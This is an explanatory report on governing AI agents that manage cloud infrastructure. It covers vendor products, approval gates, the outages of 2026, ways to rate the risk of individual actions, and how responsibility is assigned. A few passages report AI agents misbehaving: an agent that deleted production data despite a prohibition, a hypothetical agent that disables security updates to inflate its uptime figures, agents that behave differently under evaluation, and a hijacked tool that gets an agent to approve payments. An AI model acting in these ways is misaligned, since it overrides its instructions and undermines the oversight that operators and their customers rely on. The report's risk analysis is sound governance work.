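# Governing AI agents that manage critical cloud infrastructure

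## What AI agents do in cloud operations, and who depends on them

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet from companies that run large data centres. Banks, hospitals, courts and government departments do much of their daily work on these rented systems, and three American companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, supply most of them. Engineers in cloud operations, which many companies call site reliability engineering (SRE), keep the systems running. They watch for faults, find the causes, change settings, restart or replace machines, and check that the service has recovered.

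AI now does part of this job. An infrastructure agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that chooses operations on computing infrastructure and carries them out through tools. The language model produces only text, so a surrounding program extracts a command from that text, runs it and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or a limit stops it. Governing an infrastructure agent means establishing what it may do inside that loop, who gave it the authority, who monitors it, and who is accountable for damage from a wrong command.

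### The control plane and the permission to use it

A customer rents a server by sending a request to an interface, specifying the machine's size, location and network. The interfaces through which customers create, change and delete cloud resources make up the control plane. The resources then do work such as approving card payments or fetching patients' records. One control-plane command can delete a database or shut down a thousand machines within seconds, whereas a technician who pulls out the wrong cable usually disconnects one rack. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the systems and people that one wrong action can affect.

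Providers try to contain failures by dividing their data centres into regions, such as London, and each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies. If a customer runs copies of a service in two or three zones, the service should keep running when one zone fails.

Every request to the control plane carries an identity, and the provider checks what that identity is allowed to do before carrying out the request. Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles and attach each role to a set of resources. On Microsoft Azure, for instance, a Reader can view settings and measurements but not change anything, while a Contributor can create and delete resources. People, programs and agents all hold roles. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving each of them only the permissions needed for the current task. This rule is hard to follow in operations work because nobody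 knows before a fault which resource will need repair.

Most large organisations now use infrastructure as code, which means they describe the servers, networks and permissions they want in text files instead of setting them up by hand. A tool compares the files with the existing systems and sends the requests needed to make the systems match. The files are kept in a version-control system, which records the author and date of every change and keeps earlier versions that can be restored. Engineers propose changes by submitting a "pull request", a set of edits for a colleague to approve.

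An agent can repair a system by editing its configuration file and waiting for review, or by sending commands directly to the control plane. The direct route is faster, but the file then no longer matches the running system, and the next routine deployment may unexpectedly undo the repair.

### One fault, repaired three ways

Consider an invented payment processor that handles 800 payments a second. Each payment holds a connection to the database for 0.05 seconds, so on average 800 × 0.05 = 40 connections are busy. The software may open up to 100. At 14:00 a new release goes out with a typing error in one setting, and the limit drops to 30. Thirty connections, each serving 20 payments a second, can carry 600 payments. The other 200 a second, one in four, fail. (All these figures are invented.)

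At 14:02 the monitoring system raises an alert because the failure rate has passed its threshold of 1%. Diagnosis begins by ruling out the two most common explanations, since traffic is normal and the database is responding at its usual speed. The logs contain many payments that timed out waiting for a connection, and the deployment history lists a release two minutes before the alert. Comparing the old and new files shows that the release changed the connection limit. The proposed repair is to set the limit back to 100. A person or an automated system then makes the change and checks that failures stay below 1% for ten minutes and that no customer who pressed the button twice has paid twice.

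A simple script does almost none of this. It runs the same commands whenever its trigger fires. One common script restarts any service with a high failure rate. In this example, the service would handle no payments during the restart and would come back with the limit still at 30.

A playbook, which many engineers call a "runbook", does better. It is a fixed sequence of operations that people write, review and test before it runs, usually with conditions and checks. If a release went out in the last 30 minutes, the processor's playbook might restore the previous version, watch the failure rate for ten minutes, and call an engineer if the rate has not fallen. That would fix the fault, unless the 14:00 release had also changed the layout of the payments table so that the previous version could no longer read it. In that case, the same playbook would increase the failures from one payment in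 four to all of them.

An agent can read the release, notice the change to the table, and correct only the limit. Its makers promote this flexibility. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a documentation page for its Azure SRE Agent, contrasts the agent with scripts that take one action whatever the context. The agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. The page also states that the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. With so many commands available, the processor's agent could just as well pick a repair that nobody has written down or tried. It might raise the database's own connection limit, which on some systems requires restarting the database, and every payment would stop until the restart finished.

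Reviewers can read a playbook from end to end and rehearse each branch, but they can test an agent in only a sample of situations. The agent may also issue a different command in the same situation on another day.

Fixed automation can also cause serious outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a failed cleanup job at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects internet traffic. The job was supposed to remove unused blocks of internet addresses, but it treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of those that customers had brought to the service, and the disruption lasted six hours. Engineers could then find the faulty line of code, correct it, and know that this particular error would not return, whereas an agent's wrong choice may not come from a faulty line that they can correct.

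Some teams now combine the two methods. Microsoft has published instructions for adding a team's existing runbooks to the agent's knowledge base as text files. This saves a good deal of rewriting, but the runbook is now text that a model interprets. Unless a control outside the model enforces the order of the steps, earlier tests of the runbook no longer guarantee much.

### The agents on sale

AWS's product, DevOps Agent, starts an investigation automatically when a ticketing system or monitoring tool reports an incident, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*. A person can also request one. The agent goes through measurements, logs, code changes and deployment history, names a root cause and proposes a repair plan. In a worked example on AWS's engineering blog, the agent pulls logs from one supplier's system and deployment records from another's, lines them up in time, and writes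 a plan with specific steps, success criteria and a procedure for reversing the change. It posts its findings in the team's chat channel, so engineers can read the diagnosis of an overnight incident when they wake up.

Up to that point the agent only reads and recommends. AWS has since added a way for it to change resources, which requires the customer to create a second, more powerful role. Classmethod's blog post *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* calls this a rather broad grant of permissions. According to the AWS documentation quoted in the post, the role sets "the ceiling of what the agent can ever do in your account", an operator must approve every action at the moment of execution, and the agent's session then covers only the approved operation.

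AWS customers can automate more of the repair if they connect the agent to Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, themselves. AWS has published a design for lower-tier incidents in which the agent's repair plan passes automatically to Kiro, which edits the code and opens a pull request. The fix deploys once a person accepts the request, a step AWS describes as "the only human touchpoint". Human control then depends on how carefully one engineer reads the edits.

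Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a setting that controls whether an agent must ask before it acts. Permissions separately control whether the agent can reach the resource at all, and it can act only if both allow it. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it, which is known as an approval gate. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. In ReadOnly mode, the agent monitors and never acts.

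Microsoft's advice on which mode to use is fairly cautious. *Run Modes*, on the product's own site, recommends Review for production systems and critical infrastructure. The more detailed *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test environments, daily health checks and cost reports. Microsoft advises customers to start in Review, observe for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous only for triggers whose proposals they consistently approve.

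According to the documentation, the gates that Azure enforces apply to operations on Azure infrastructure, while other actions follow the response plan the customer has set. A customer who chooses Review should therefore check which of the agent's tools the gate covers. If the agent lacks a permission that an action needs, it requests temporary access through a sign-in procedure that lets a program act on behalf of a user. The agent's own role therefore doesn't set the limit on what it can do, whereas AWS describes its agent's role as that limit.

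Waiting for a person to approve the agent's action prolongs an outage. At the hypothetical payment processor, where 200 payments fail every second, 12,000 fail for each minute of waiting, and 120,000 fail if the approver takes ten minutes to reach a laptop. Losses like these will create pressure to switch to Autonomous. Whether the switch is wise depends on how often the agent is right, which can't be determined from the providers' product descriptions.

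### What tests of operations work measure

Two public benchmarks from early 2025 set the pattern for measuring how well agents do this work. Microsoft researchers and university colleagues built AIOpsLab, which runs small applications on a test cluster, introduces a fault, and tests whether an agent can detect it, locate it, explain its cause or repair it. IBM researchers and their partners built ITBench, which covers reliability, security compliance and cost management. In ITBench's first release, agents built on leading models of the time resolved 13.8% of the reliability scenarios. That figure shows how hard the work was for the first generation of agents, but those models are long out of date, so it doesn't indicate what a product sold at the end of 2026 can do.

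Even a higher score would leave much unknown about how an agent would perform in production. The test applications are small compared with a bank's systems, and the testers know what they broke, whereas real incidents often have several causes that would be harmless separately. Counting resolved faults also reveals little about side effects. An agent can score the same whether it repairs a fault immediately or on its third attempt, after two that would have cut off live customers. A test cluster also has no customers, half-finished payments, or human approvers who may be unavailable.

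An operator can gather better evidence from its own systems, and Microsoft's observation period is a sensible way to begin, but a perfect record over a few weeks is still compatible with a high failure rate. Suppose the invented processor sees 12 incidents in four weeks and its engineers judge all 12 proposals correct. If the incidents are independent and of similar difficulty, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at the usual 95% level is about 22%, the value of p for which (1 − p)^12 = 0.05. An agent that fails in one incident out of five could plausibly get through the four weeks without an error. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take about 60 correct proposals in a row, and because Microsoft advises switching one type of trigger at a time, each type would need about 60 of its own.

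No operator will ever collect such a record for rare and severe faults. Two outages in the autumn of 2026 were of this kind. They are evidence of how much depends on the systems that agents are beginning to manage, but not of how agents fail. Google traced its outage to a cable and a misconfigured controller, and Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause of its outage.

### London, 20 October

Google's London region has three zones. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), the data centre that houses one of them normally draws power through two separate feeds. On 20 October one feed was switched off for repairs, after a generator test six days earlier had revealed problems. At 06:53 an underground cable outside the site failed and cut off the other feed.

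Diesel generators should have started within the five minutes or so that the batteries can cover. They did not, because the industrial controller that starts them had its sensors on the wrong side of the open switch, so it detected live voltage on the feed under repair and gave no start signal. A backup controller ran the same logic and made the same error. The controller also blocked staff from transferring the load remotely, and by 07:00 the batteries were empty.

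Standby power reached the site at 07:54, but the servers did not come back immediately because storage devices that had lost power mid-operation needed checking first. Engineers also held services back to avoid losing data. Google puts the duration at 6 hours and 8 minutes, ending at 13:08, when 99.5% of virtual machines were working. Customers of its container management service waited 7 hours and 34 minutes for a final resolution. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* gives roughly eight hours for the whole event, which was probably closer to some customers' experience.

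The effects of losing one zone should have stayed in that zone, but Google gives two reasons why they spread. Customers' systems all moved to the neighbouring zones at once and used up the spare capacity there, and parts of the region's control plane depended on components in the failed zone. As a result, requests to create or change resources failed more often across the region. An infrastructure agent working there would have met the same errors, because it makes repairs by sending such requests.

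During the failure, customers of Revolut, an online bank, could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, and customers of Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and HSBC also reported trouble. International Business Times UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) mentions a woman who could not see a transfer from a relative; her app's automated assistant told her that no incoming payment was pending. The video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales also went down. Geo News' *Google Cloud outage* (2026) reported a warning from the Criminal Bar Association that barristers could not proceed with trials and other hearings.

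Google has since corrected the controller and rewritten the emergency procedure, which now includes starting the generators by hand. The site's staff practise it twice per shift.

### Microsoft 365, 12–13 November

Three weeks later Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed worldwide. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, which is 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft attributed it to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI".

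The trouble began with a fix that Microsoft installed in July on its gateway servers, the machines that receive users' connections and pass them on. The fix contained a defect that could make a server seize up under heavy load, but it ran worldwide for more than three months without causing any problem. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a statement by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, explaining that load tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, on which it does less harm.

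On 12 November, at 01:07 UTC, traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service moved onto the same gateway as a routine step. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. No problems appeared for 15 hours. Then American usage reached its daily peak and servers began to fail. The system redirected their traffic to the remaining servers, which overloaded those too, and in less than two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure but did not.

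That delay should worry anyone who judges an operation by checking the service afterwards. The Teams move would have passed the hypothetical payment processor's ten-minute check, and even a ten-hour check.

Recovery was slow because Microsoft's rollback tools could not quickly reverse a months-old change, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Waiting traffic also overloaded servers that came back, and they stopped working again. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to the pool, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). No email was permanently lost, but much of it arrived late.

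In Britain the outage affected hundreds of the National Health Service's hospitals, family doctors' practices and community services. Some operations did not go ahead, some staff went back to paper records, and urgent referrals, including those for cancer, were disrupted. Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage* reports a union leader's statement that emergency call handlers could not pass on patients' details in the normal way, although the response to life-threatening calls appeared unaffected. Vedomosti's *Sky News* (2026), a summary of the British broadcaster's coverage, reports that a court in Manchester sent jurors home early. The outage also caused trouble for the US House of Representatives, Australia's federal police and a computer service that Japanese officials use every day. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of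 about $7 billion, though this is a rough guess because it was made so soon after the event.

The outage also disrupted services that depend on email. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reported that Worcestershire County Council lost access to its portals for adult and children's social care because users log in with a message sent by email. Anthropic's connector to Microsoft 365 also returned errors for many mail, calendar and search requests, and OpenAI reported faults in its own connector. An infrastructure agent that sent its approval requests by Outlook would have had trouble getting an answer for most of a day, whichever cloud it was working on.

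## Assessing which actions an agent may take

An operator that buys one of these products should decide what to let it do by listing its possible actions and rating the risk of each one. Microsoft's customers can choose a run mode for each type of trigger, but the trigger is a poor guide to risk because the same alert may lead an agent to restart one server or to delete a disk. A single rating for the whole agent is no better, since basing it on the most dangerous command the agent could run makes harmless restarts wait for approval, and basing it on the typical command lets deletions go through unchecked.

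Listing actions also keeps the work manageable. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes a forecast by the research company Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. Nobody will assess that many agents separately, but many of them will use the same operations, which make a much shorter list.

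### From a list of actions to a decision

The list of actions to assess should start from the permissions attached to the agent's role, since old logs show only what the agent has done so far. Every entry needs limits. An engineer can rate "restart one server, at most three in ten minutes", but not "restart servers", which includes restarting all of them at once. The cap matters because agents may chain actions in unplanned sequences that turn minor errors into major ones, a danger that six government agencies describe in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. No list will cover everything an agent could do with a provider's whole command-line tool, so any unlisted action should be prohibited.

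The operator then rates each action on blast radius, reversibility, speed of harm and ease of detection. Blast radius includes services that depend on the affected system in ways its owner may not know about, as Worcestershire's social care portals depended on email. Reversibility covers the effects of a change as well as the setting itself. An engineer can restore an old network route in seconds, but doing so does not complete the payments that failed in the meantime. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

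Speed of harm is the time between the command and the damage, and the operator should compare it with the time a person needs to react. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can act. Ease of detection depends on how long an error can go unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that disables security updates to avoid reboots because its goal is to maximise a system's uptime. The uptime figures would improve, and nobody might notice the missing updates until an intruder exploited one.

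Adding the four ratings into a single score would be a mistake, because a quick and visible failure could then offset a permanent one. It is better to set conditions:

- **Free execution:** an error would affect few customers, monitoring would reveal it within minutes, and the operator could undo nearly all of its effects.
- **Execution with approval:** an error would be serious but survivable, and an approver would have the time and information to judge the proposal.
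- **Prohibition:** an error would be permanent, and the organisation or its customers could not absorb the loss.

Some actions are too urgent to wait for an approver and too dangerous to leave to a model. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) accept full automation for routine operation and for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, provided that the system's design and safeguards keep it safe. They require human approval for service restoration and reconfiguration. They write mainly about robots and argue from principle, without measurements, but their condition about design also applies to cloud operations, where it favours a playbook over an agent.

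Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorted its own IT support tickets in a similar way, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer's approval before acting. It does not act on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes.

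Dayos classifies every action in the automatic group as fully reversible, which is doubtful for password resets. The user who asks for help also confirms the agent's proposal. If that user is an impostor who copies files after the reset, resetting the password again will not undo the copying.

### The payment processor's figures

The hypothetical payment processor is considering letting its agent restart servers, change which data centre payments are routed to, and delete unneeded storage. A wrong restart interrupts a few payments. A wrong route sends payments to a site that cannot process them. A wrong deletion destroys records of payments that the firm has accepted but not yet settled with the banks. In this example, 1 in 1,000 actions of each kind is wrong. This rate and all the figures in the table are invented.

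| Action | Actions per month | Loss per error | Expected monthly loss | Chance of at least one error in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server restart | 2,000 | $500 | $1,000 | almost 100% |
| Routing change | 100 | $400,000 | $40,000 | 70% |
| Storage deletion | 5 | $5 million | $25,000 | 6% |

The expected loss is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate and the loss per error. For routing changes, that is 100 × 0.001 × $400,000 = $40,000. The last column is 1 − 0.999^n, where n is the number of actions in a year.

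Server restarts meet the conditions for execution without approval, provided that the agent can restart only a few at a time. The payment processor will see about two wrong restarts a month, which it can tolerate. Routing changes need approval because an error would stop payments across a whole site within seconds, though the firm would survive it. Deletions should be prohibited because the loss is permanent and the firm may not notice it until it reconciles its accounts with the banks.

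Crowell & Moring mention a technology company whose agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, even though its written instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands.

The losses in the table do not account for approvers, who will catch some wrong routing proposals, or for a waiting period before deletions take effect, which could make the $5 million loss much smaller.

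### When one error can close the firm

For a firm that cannot pay $5 million, deletions are a bigger problem than routing changes, even though their expected loss is lower, at $25,000 a month compared with $40,000.

Suppose the processor has $3 million in cash and credit, and that letting the agent delete storage promptly would save $30,000 a month in fees and labour. (These figures are invented too.) On average the firm would come out $5,000 ahead each month, but that average combines about 199 months in which it saves $30,000 with one month in which it goes out of business and can't make up the loss later. With five deletions a month, the chance of at least one wrong deletion is 6% in the first year and 26% over five years.

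One remedy is to count the true cost of the business closing. If the business is worth $60 million, the expected loss from deletions rises to 5 × 0.001 × $60 million = $300,000 a month, and the agent no longer looks like a bargain. The calculation still leaves out the harm to customers whose payments disappeared. A hospital doing the same calculation would also have to put a price on a patient's death.

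A simpler method is to limit the chance of ruin first, then compare expected losses only among actions within that limit. If the processor's board will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an agent's error closes the firm, and the agent makes 60 deletions a year, it can make no more than about one such error per 60,000 deletions. The board would need evidence that the agent is that reliable.

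### How many error-free runs are enough

The equation that gave an upper limit of 22% after 12 correct proposals can also be solved for the number of runs. To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below p, the operator needs n independent actions without an error, a run so long that an agent with error rate p would complete it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

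The logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p. The answer is therefore about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 error-free runs. (The exact figure is 2,995.)

At the processor's hypothetical volumes, collecting 3,000 runs would take six weeks for restarts, 30 months for routing changes and 50 years for deletions. Showing that deletions meet the board's limit of 1 in 60,000 would require 180,000 clean runs, which would take 3,000 years.

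Even these times are optimistic, because they assume the agent makes no errors. A single error raises the number of runs required from about 3,000 to about 4,700. An agent that errs once in 2,000 actions, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error.

Assuming independence also makes the evidence for frequent actions look stronger than it is. If the 2,000 restarts a month come from 40 incidents, in each of which the agent decides to restart 50 servers for the same reason, the processor observes only 40 decisions a month. Collecting 3,000 decisions would then take more than six years. An operator should count decisions, preferably ones made under different conditions, before it relies on a large total.

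The processor could get some of the missing numbers by having the agent carry out thousands of deletions on copies of its storage. An agent that failed this rehearsal would certainly not be ready, but success would be weaker evidence that it was. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, and that current tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions.

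A model update also weakens the evidence. The clean runs came from the old model, and the new one may handle an unusual case differently even if it does better on average. Suppose the supplier replaces the model every six months. The processor would then collect at most 600 routing changes and 30 deletions on any one version. If all of them were clean, that would be enough to show an error rate below 1 in 200 for routing changes and below about 1 in 10 for deletions. Some of the old evidence still counts, because successive versions usually have much in common, but the operator has no formula for how much. It should at least repeat its rehearsals and require approval for the riskier actions again for a while.

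*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) argues that agents should gain autonomy in stages as they demonstrate reliability. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. An agent can build that record with restarts, which are frequent and do little harm when they go wrong, but deletions are too rare and too harmful when wrong for any agent to demonstrate its reliability at them on the job.

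### Failures shared by many firms

These calculations cover the processor in isolation. But many firms will run their agents on the same few models from the same few providers, so those agents may make the same mistake at the same time.

If 50 processors like this one each made five deletions a month with the same error rate, and their errors were independent, the chance that ten or more would make a wrong deletion in the same month would be less than one in a trillion. If all 50 agents instead used one model, and a shared change such as a new format for backup labels misled them all at once in one month out of 200, each firm would face the same risk as before and the average number of errors would hardly change, but all 50 firms would lose their records together. Real agents will fall between these extremes, because firms give them different data, instructions and permissions.

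Insurance can protect a firm from a ruinous loss, but it is less reliable when many firms suffer losses at once. An insurer covering 50 firms can pay for one firm's $5 million loss out of the other 49 firms' premiums. If all 50 lose that much in the same month, it can't easily pay the $250 million.

Having one agent check another is also less reliable when both run on the same model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Two agents that each err once in 1,000 cases will both be wrong about once in a million cases if their errors are independent. But if they share a model, the second may repeat the first one's error nearly every time, as Google's backup controller did in London.

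If customers' agents share a provider and its service fails, they all stop at once, possibly during the incident they should be repairing. Agents that work correctly can also interfere with one another. If they are built on one model, they will probably tend to choose the same fallback location and overcrowd it, as customers' systems did in Google's neighbouring zones in October. An operator rating a routing change should therefore ask what would happen if every other customer made the same change in the same minute.

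The agencies' guidance describes a related problem, in which errors spread through connected agents and tools. But agents that share a model can fail in the same way without being connected at all. IMDA lists using an outside supplier among the factors that make failure more likely, because the customer may see and control less of what the agent does. That is true, but even a customer that could see everything its own agent did would not see that 49 others were about to do the same thing.

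### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

At the start of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released guidance that Crowell & Moring describe as the intelligence alliance's first specifically on AI agents. It divides the risks into five categories, which the US National Security Agency summarised in its announcement (NSA, 2026).

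Privilege risks arise when an agent has more permissions than its task requires, which makes a compromise more damaging. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to that agent can approve payments. Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts. Behaviour risks include misread instructions, deception, and shortcuts such as the disabled security updates.

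Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. A small planning fault can spread through these connections until the whole system runs short of resources. Accountability risks arise because several agents may contribute to one payment approval, and investigators may not be able to tell from the agents' separate logs which one caused an error.

The categories help an operator find the ways an action could go wrong, whereas the four ratings measure how bad the result would be. The categories also help reveal a weakness in the processor's figures: an error rate of 1 in 1,000 describes mistakes that fall at random among the agent's actions, but an attacker who has gained control of the agent will choose the $5 million deletion.

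The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Applied to whole fields of work, this would rule out nearly everything an infrastructure agent does at a bank or hospital. But the same document includes controls for high-stakes actions. The agencies recommend human approval before an agent resets systems or deletes critical records, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions. They also advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand an agent's access and autonomy in phases.

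The agencies probably mean that organisations should give agents only low-risk tasks for now, and that the other controls are for organisations that give agents riskier tasks or for agents that act outside their approved tasks. They want designers to prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. They advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature.

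### The case for wider use

Waiting for approval during an outage can cost more than letting the agent act. Suppose the invented processor loses 120,000 payments during a ten-minute wait for approval of a routing change that could have restored service immediately. At $0.30 per payment, the wait costs $36,000. If a wrong change costs $400,000, acting immediately is cheaper on average as long as the agent is wrong less than 9% of the time. At 1 error in 1,000, the expected loss from acting immediately is $400.

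By the rule of three, about 32 runs without an error are enough to show an error rate below 9%. These runs would have to be emergency changes, because success at routine changes is weak evidence of what an agent will do when half the monitoring is down. With two emergencies a month, the processor would need 16 months. It could then let the agent take one narrow emergency action without approval, such as moving traffic from a failed site to another with confirmed spare capacity, and still require approval for all other routing changes.

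Banning agents also returns the work to people, who make mistakes too. If the processor's engineers delete the wrong storage once in 500 attempts, banning the agent doubles the risk of closure. The processor should therefore measure the error rate of its manual procedure before assuming that it is safer. It may well be safer if two people check each deletion against separate records, because two people are less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of a model.

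The American government also wants wider use of agents. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a proposal for guidance on critical infrastructure, states NIST's aim of giving all such sectors more confidence to deploy them. Its examples of suitable systems include agents that respond autonomously to cyber security incidents within tested limits. Dayos offers some evidence of the benefit, having replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. But the case study gives no error rate, and handling a company's internal support tickets is much easier than running a payment network.

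The arguments for speed are strongest for actions that are frequent, urgent and survivable if they go wrong. They justify letting agents perform restarts freely, and perhaps the narrow emergency route. The Five Eyes advice would forbid both if a regulator read it as a ban on agents in critical systems. If the advice is applied to individual actions instead, it is sound for deletions. The arguments for speed don't apply to deletions, since a firm loses very little by waiting a day to delete old storage.

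### The frameworks of Singapore and NIST

An operator that wants to rate actions now will get more help from Singapore's framework than from NIST's. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 and updated it in June. The framework includes a table that separates the factors that make an error worse from those that make one more likely. Impact depends on how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its changes can be reversed. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, and exposure to untrusted data.

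IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent does something unusual. It also notes that some work is better left to fixed procedures. After an organisation applies its controls, it has to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

The table is meant for assessing whole uses of an agent rather than individual actions. MSD, a drug company in another IMDA case study, sorts its agents into five levels of agency and reviews each level differently. That may suit agents that draft clinical documents, but an infrastructure agent's actions vary so much in risk that Dayos's sorting by type of task is a better model. An operator should also add speed of harm, which the table omits even though IMDA discusses elsewhere how agents can act faster than people can oversee them.

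NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, is older and more general. It covers all kinds of AI under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An operator could rate actions under "map" and "measure", but would have to supply its own method. NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice on *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which have little to do with infrastructure agents.

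More specific American guidance is on the way. The critical infrastructure profile that Sheh and Stanley propose would address predictable behaviour, safe failure and rigorous testing, but their note describes only its planned scope. NIST is also preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to specific kinds of system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed subjects. NIST changed the name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. So far, the page has an outline only for predictive AI.

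In the same month, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. It is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include a structured risk assessment before deployment. For the processor, that assessment could consist of the list of actions, their ratings and the board's limit on the chance of ruin.

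## Assigning responsibility for an agent's actions

Once an operator has decided what its agent may do, it has to settle who is responsible when the agent makes a mistake. "Responsible" has several meanings, and people who argue about blame after an incident often use different ones. Suppose the payment processor's agent proposes a routing change, an engineer approves it, and payments go to a site that can't process them. The agent did the task. The head of operations has to answer for it by explaining to merchants why the firm let an agent change routes. The firm pays for the failed payments. Several parties could have prevented the error, including the engineer, who could have rejected the proposal, and the agent's vendor, which could have built in a check on the site's capacity.

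When an engineer changes infrastructure by hand, the engineer could have decided against the change and has to explain the result, although the employer usually pays for any damage. An AI agent can make the same change but can't be held accountable or pay for damage, so an operator has to assign those responsibilities to people and companies.

### Answering, paying and preventing

People may have to answer for harm even when they aren't at fault. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows a philosopher's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but the parents can still demand an explanation, and the driver would wrong them by shrugging off the death as bad luck. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they took every reasonable care. He admits that most philosophers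 don't count this as genuine moral responsibility. The rule still makes sense for operators, because customers who lose money deserve an explanation before anyone has established fault.

Making an organisation pay for harm does not necessarily prevent it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that human operators who consider a shortcut know they may lose their standing or job, and this affects what they choose. An agent has no career to lose. After a harmful command, the organisation pays and its engineers adjust the agent, but neither prospect deterred the agent when it selected the command. DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that this is nothing new, since nobody punishes an autopilot either and the law pursues the firms that build and use it. He argues that liability gives a firm a reason to be careful, but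 the firm still has to set up permissions, reviews and records before the agent acts.

For a mistaken command, responsibility usually divides among the parties like this:

| Party | Part in the action | Answers for | Pays | Can prevent it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model that produces the command | The model's known weaknesses and changes between versions | What its contracts and product law require | Correcting or withdrawing the model |
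| Agent vendor | Supplies the program that runs the command | Whether limits and approval gates work as described | Up to the limit in its contract | Improving checks and default settings |
| Cloud provider | Carries out any request with valid permission | Correct permission checks and a working control plane | Usually credits against the customer's bill | Rejecting or delaying dangerous requests |
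| Deploying organisation | Connects the agent to live systems | The service that its customers receive | Most of the loss | Withholding permissions, or not using the agent |
| Accountable owner | Decides what the agent may do | That decision, and the agent's supervision | Rarely anything personally | Narrowing permissions or stopping the agent |
| Approving engineer | Accepts or rejects a proposal | The checks that time and information allowed | Rarely anything personally | Rejecting that proposal |

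One company may appear in several rows. AWS and Microsoft are each a cloud provider and an agent vendor, and a bank that builds its own agent is both the vendor and the deploying organisation.

### What the provider and the customer each secure

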